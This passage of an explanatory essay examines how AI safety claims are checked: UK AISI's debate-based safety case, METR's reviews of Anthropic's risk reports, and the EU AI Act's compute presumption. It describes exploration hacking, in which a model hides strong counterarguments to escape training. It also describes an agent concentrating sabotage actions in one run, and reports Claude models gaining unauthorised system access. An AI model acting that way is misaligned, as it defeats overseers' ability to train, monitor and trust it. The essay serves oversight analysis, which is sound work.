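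The theorem takes human judgement as its standard of truth, so the developer also has to show that the judgements lead to correct answers. UK AISI imagines an impossibly long computation in which the debaters expand every argument and people judge every end point. Debate should reach the same answers with far less work, but those answers could still be wrong. People may share a bias, or the program that imitates them in training may misrepresent their views. A dishonest debater could also use a word in different senses in two subclaims. A judge who sees only one subclaim would miss the switch, and prover-estimator debate has no rule against it.

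Some true conclusions may also be hard to defend in a debate. For example, an experienced researcher's sense of which experiment is worth running may have no step-by-step justification. The protocol needs stable arguments, but UK AISI left the space for evidence of stability blank. UK AISI expects the protocol to return no answer when an argument is unstable, which is safe but not useful.

#### What training has to add

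A proof that good strategies exist doesn't show that training will find them, and Guan and Hou's small models didn't find them. UK AISI worries most about exploration hacking, in which a model deliberately avoids trying a strategy so that training can't reinforce it. An estimator might, for example, hide a strong counterargument from people by never using it. To an overseer, that estimator would look the same as one that had found nothing wrong.

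The safety case therefore requires "exploration guarantees", meaning evidence that the models aren't passing up large rewards. One idea is to freeze the prover and train the estimator further against it. If the prover's reward hardly falls, the earlier training probably didn't miss much. But the estimator could hold back during the extra training too. UK AISI calls the lack of reliable guarantees a major gap.

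#### Why single errors have to be tolerable

For the third link, the company holds debates about the system's answers and actions while it is in use, and regularly retrains it on the results. Let ρ be the most that one bad decision can cost, k the number of decisions between retraining sessions, T the total number of decisions, and ε′ the error rate at the end of training. Leaving out constant factors, UK AISI expects the total loss to be at most about

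ρk√T + ρε′T.

The first term is the cost of correcting mistakes late, and the second is the cost of errors that training never removes. Suppose ρ is $100, k is 50 and ε′ is 1%. After a million decisions the terms are $5 million and $1 million, or $6 per decision. After 100 million decisions they are $50 million and $100 million, or $1.50 per decision. Late correction costs less and less per decision, but the remaining errors still cost $1 per decision. If one bad decision could cost a billion dollars, the same 1% would allow one such loss in every hundred decisions.

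The fourth link depends on how many bad actions it takes to sabotage a paper. Suppose the agent takes 1,000 actions in a run, 0.1% of its actions are bad on average, and sabotaging the paper takes ten bad actions. If bad actions occur independently, the chance of ten or more in one run is about one in nine million. But an agent that wanted to cause harm wouldn't spread its bad actions at random. Over 1,000 runs, an average of 0.1% allows 1,000 bad actions, enough to fill one entire run.

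UK AISI tries to make such concentration harder by resetting the datacentre and debating each finished paper several times. The company uses a paper only if it passes every debate. If it fails one, the company loses a 12-hour run that would have replaced a week or two of human work, so the fallback is acceptable by design. In a high-stakes setting the fallback wouldn't be acceptable, and the third and fourth links would both fail, because one error could do irreparable damage before the next retraining.

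UK AISI concludes that the argument "is not strong with current techniques". It lists exploration, stability, systematic human error and high-stakes settings as open problems, along with how far honest answers lead to good behaviour.

*Clear, Compelling Arguments* (2026) criticizes AI safety cases more broadly for tending to justify systems that developers have already built. Engineers in safety-critical industries instead use a safety case throughout a system's life to find and reduce hazards. Rejecting a safety case is also most expensive once the system is built.

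### METR's reviews of Anthropic's risk reports

Anthropic has published arguments about the risks of its own models since 2025. The first, *Anthropic's Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (Bowman, Wagner and colleagues, 2025), was written as practice for possible future obligations. It concluded that the risk from misaligned models, which pursue goals their developer didn't intend, was very low but not negligible.

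Anthropic's August *Risk Report* (2026) supports its conclusion about misalignment with eight claims. One is that the models are unlikely to have strong covert capabilities, and another is that severe misalignment throughout a model's behaviour is very unlikely to have gone unnoticed. The company rated the risk "low", up from "very low" in February, and according to SiliconANGLE it attributed the change to recent cybersecurity incidents. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) describes three of these incidents, in which Claude models gained unauthorised access to real computer systems after an error in a test environment let them reach the internet.

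In October, METR published Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026), *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*. Barnes had earlier described obfuscated arguments. The reviewers' best guess was that the risk was low, as Anthropic had concluded, but they called the company's report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment". They weren't confident that its methods would reveal a higher risk if there were one. They agreed with the conclusion mainly because the models' capabilities were limited, and gave less weight to safeguards and alignment training. After seeing examples that Anthropic had withheld from the public version, they thought its monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested.

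Anthropic had the right to veto the review or redact parts of it, but removed nothing. After the company gave feedback, Jurkovic and colleagues clarified some wording and improved one point in the method, but did not change any conclusions.

#### Unproved but probably true

A failed safety argument, like a verifier's rejection, doesn't show that its conclusion is false. But unlike a verifier in a protocol, METR could use other evidence, as it did in an earlier review published in May (METR, 2026). Anthropic had argued that its model Claude Opus 4.6 posed very little risk of catastrophe through automating research. METR found that the staff survey behind the argument was too small and poorly framed, and that Anthropic had counted a missing answer as a "no". On Anthropic's evidence alone, METR would probably have disagreed with the conclusion. It agreed because of its own tests and because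 nobody had publicly reported that the model had automated a key field of research.

A reviewer who fills gaps in a developer's argument will probably reach a more accurate conclusion, but also relieves the developer of part of its burden of proof, as a judge does by supplying a party's arguments. If developers come to expect this help, they have less reason to gather good evidence. METR partly avoids this problem by stating separately whether the argument is adequate and whether the conclusion is probably right.

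The grounds for agreement in October may also not hold for later models, which may be more capable. Anthropic acknowledges in its report that models may have stronger covert capabilities than it believes, and that capabilities could change suddenly with scale. As models improve, the company will have to rely more on the evidence about alignment and safeguards, the part METR found unconvincing.

A best guess may also be too weak for the decision at hand. If wrongly accepting a safety claim is 1,000 times as bad as wrongly rejecting it, the threshold formula requires a probability of about 99.9% that the claim is true. A report whose methods might miss a higher risk can't raise the probability much. For example, if such a report would conclude "low" 95% of the time when the risk is low and 80% of the time when it is high, the likelihood ratio is only about 1.2.

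#### No consequence for failing

In law, a party that fails to meet its burden of proof loses, but nobody had to bear any consequence when METR found Anthropic's argument inadequate. Gyges (2026), in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, objects that METR has close social ties to the company, which can revoke any authority METR has over it. An unconvinced reviewer could publish criticism but couldn't take a model out of use. In practice, the default outcome therefore favoured the developer, even though the developer was presenting the proof.

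In September 2026, Anthropic promised outside evaluators ongoing access similar to an employee's. Better access helps them find evidence but doesn't answer the objection about authority.

Ajeya Cotra of METR thinks it is too early to talk about verification. In *Evidence about risk should be transparent* (2026), she argues that companies' safety claims are too imprecise to prove or disprove, so companies and outside investigators first need to produce and publish much more concrete evidence. In legal terms, she wants the burden of production to come before the burden of persuasion. Publishing the evidence would also let other scientists judge the evaluators, although the redactions in November show how far commercial secrecy can limit this.

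### A presumption in the EU AI Act

The European Union's AI Act attaches a legal consequence to an unmet burden. It presumes that a general-purpose AI model poses systemic risk if its training used more than 10²⁵ floating-point operations (basic calculations such as additions and multiplications). The European Commission's *Article 51* contains the classification rules, in a version dated 27 July 2026 with the latest amendments.

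A common estimate of training compute is six times the number of parameters times the number of training tokens. By this estimate, a model with 100 billion parameters trained on 16 trillion tokens falls just under the threshold (9.6 × 10²⁴ operations), and one of the same size trained on 17 trillion exceeds it (1.02 × 10²⁵). Only the second model would start with a presumption against it, although the two would probably behave much alike.

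The European Commission's *Article 52* gives the procedure.

1. The provider must notify the Commission within two weeks of meeting the threshold, or of learning that its model will meet it.
2. With the notification, the provider may argue that the model "exceptionally" poses no systemic risk because of its specific characteristics.
3. If the arguments aren't sufficiently substantiated and the provider hasn't demonstrated the absence of systemic risk, the Commission rejects them and the classification stands.

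The third step, as the law firm Hannes Snellman reproduces it, puts the burden of persuasion on the provider, who must do more than raise doubt about the risk. The Commission can also designate a model on its own initiative, using criteria in an annex to the Act. If the model is below the threshold, the Commission has to make the case for classification itself.

A provider may have to argue its case before its model exists. Mishcon de Reya's *Recital 112*, which reproduces the Act's explanation of the procedure, points out that companies plan and allocate computing power before training. A provider can therefore know before training that a model will pass the threshold, but it has no test results to offer at that stage. Even with a finished model, a provider would struggle to prove that no serious risk exists, because tests cover only the uses that somebody thought to try. Some harmless models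 will therefore probably stay in the systemic-risk category.

This is easier to accept because the fallback is classification, which only requires the provider to evaluate the model, reduce systemic risks, report serious incidents and protect the model against theft. Wrongly classifying a harmless model therefore wastes money and effort, but people can still use it.

### What false rejections cost

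A strict check can discard a lot of good work. In UK AISI's sketch, a paper has to pass all of several debates. If the company holds ten debates with independent outcomes, and a sound paper has a 95% chance of passing each one, the company will discard about 40% of its sound papers. Kirchner and colleagues found that training a model to be checkable can also reduce its accuracy, an effect called the legibility tax.

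Cotra reports that OpenAI and Anthropic both said they had slowed reinforcement learning to improve safety after the incidents of 2026. They did so voluntarily, though, and a company losing customers to a faster rival may decide differently.

The evidence on pressure to relax the rules is mostly indirect. Industry lobbyists have asked the EU to raise its compute threshold, arguing that it is too blunt and covers too many models. Anthropic changed its own thresholds for automated AI research and for biological and chemical weapons between its February and August reports. A new threshold can be stricter or better defined, but when a company sets its own thresholds, outsiders need to see its reasons before they can tell whether a change is an improvement or a concession to pressure.

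Overseers can make rejection less disruptive, which reduces the pressure without weakening a check. For example, they might keep the previous model running, or let the rejected one work in isolation while its developer looks for better evidence. But this makes it easier for the developer to try again, so the overseer would have to limit repeated attempts.
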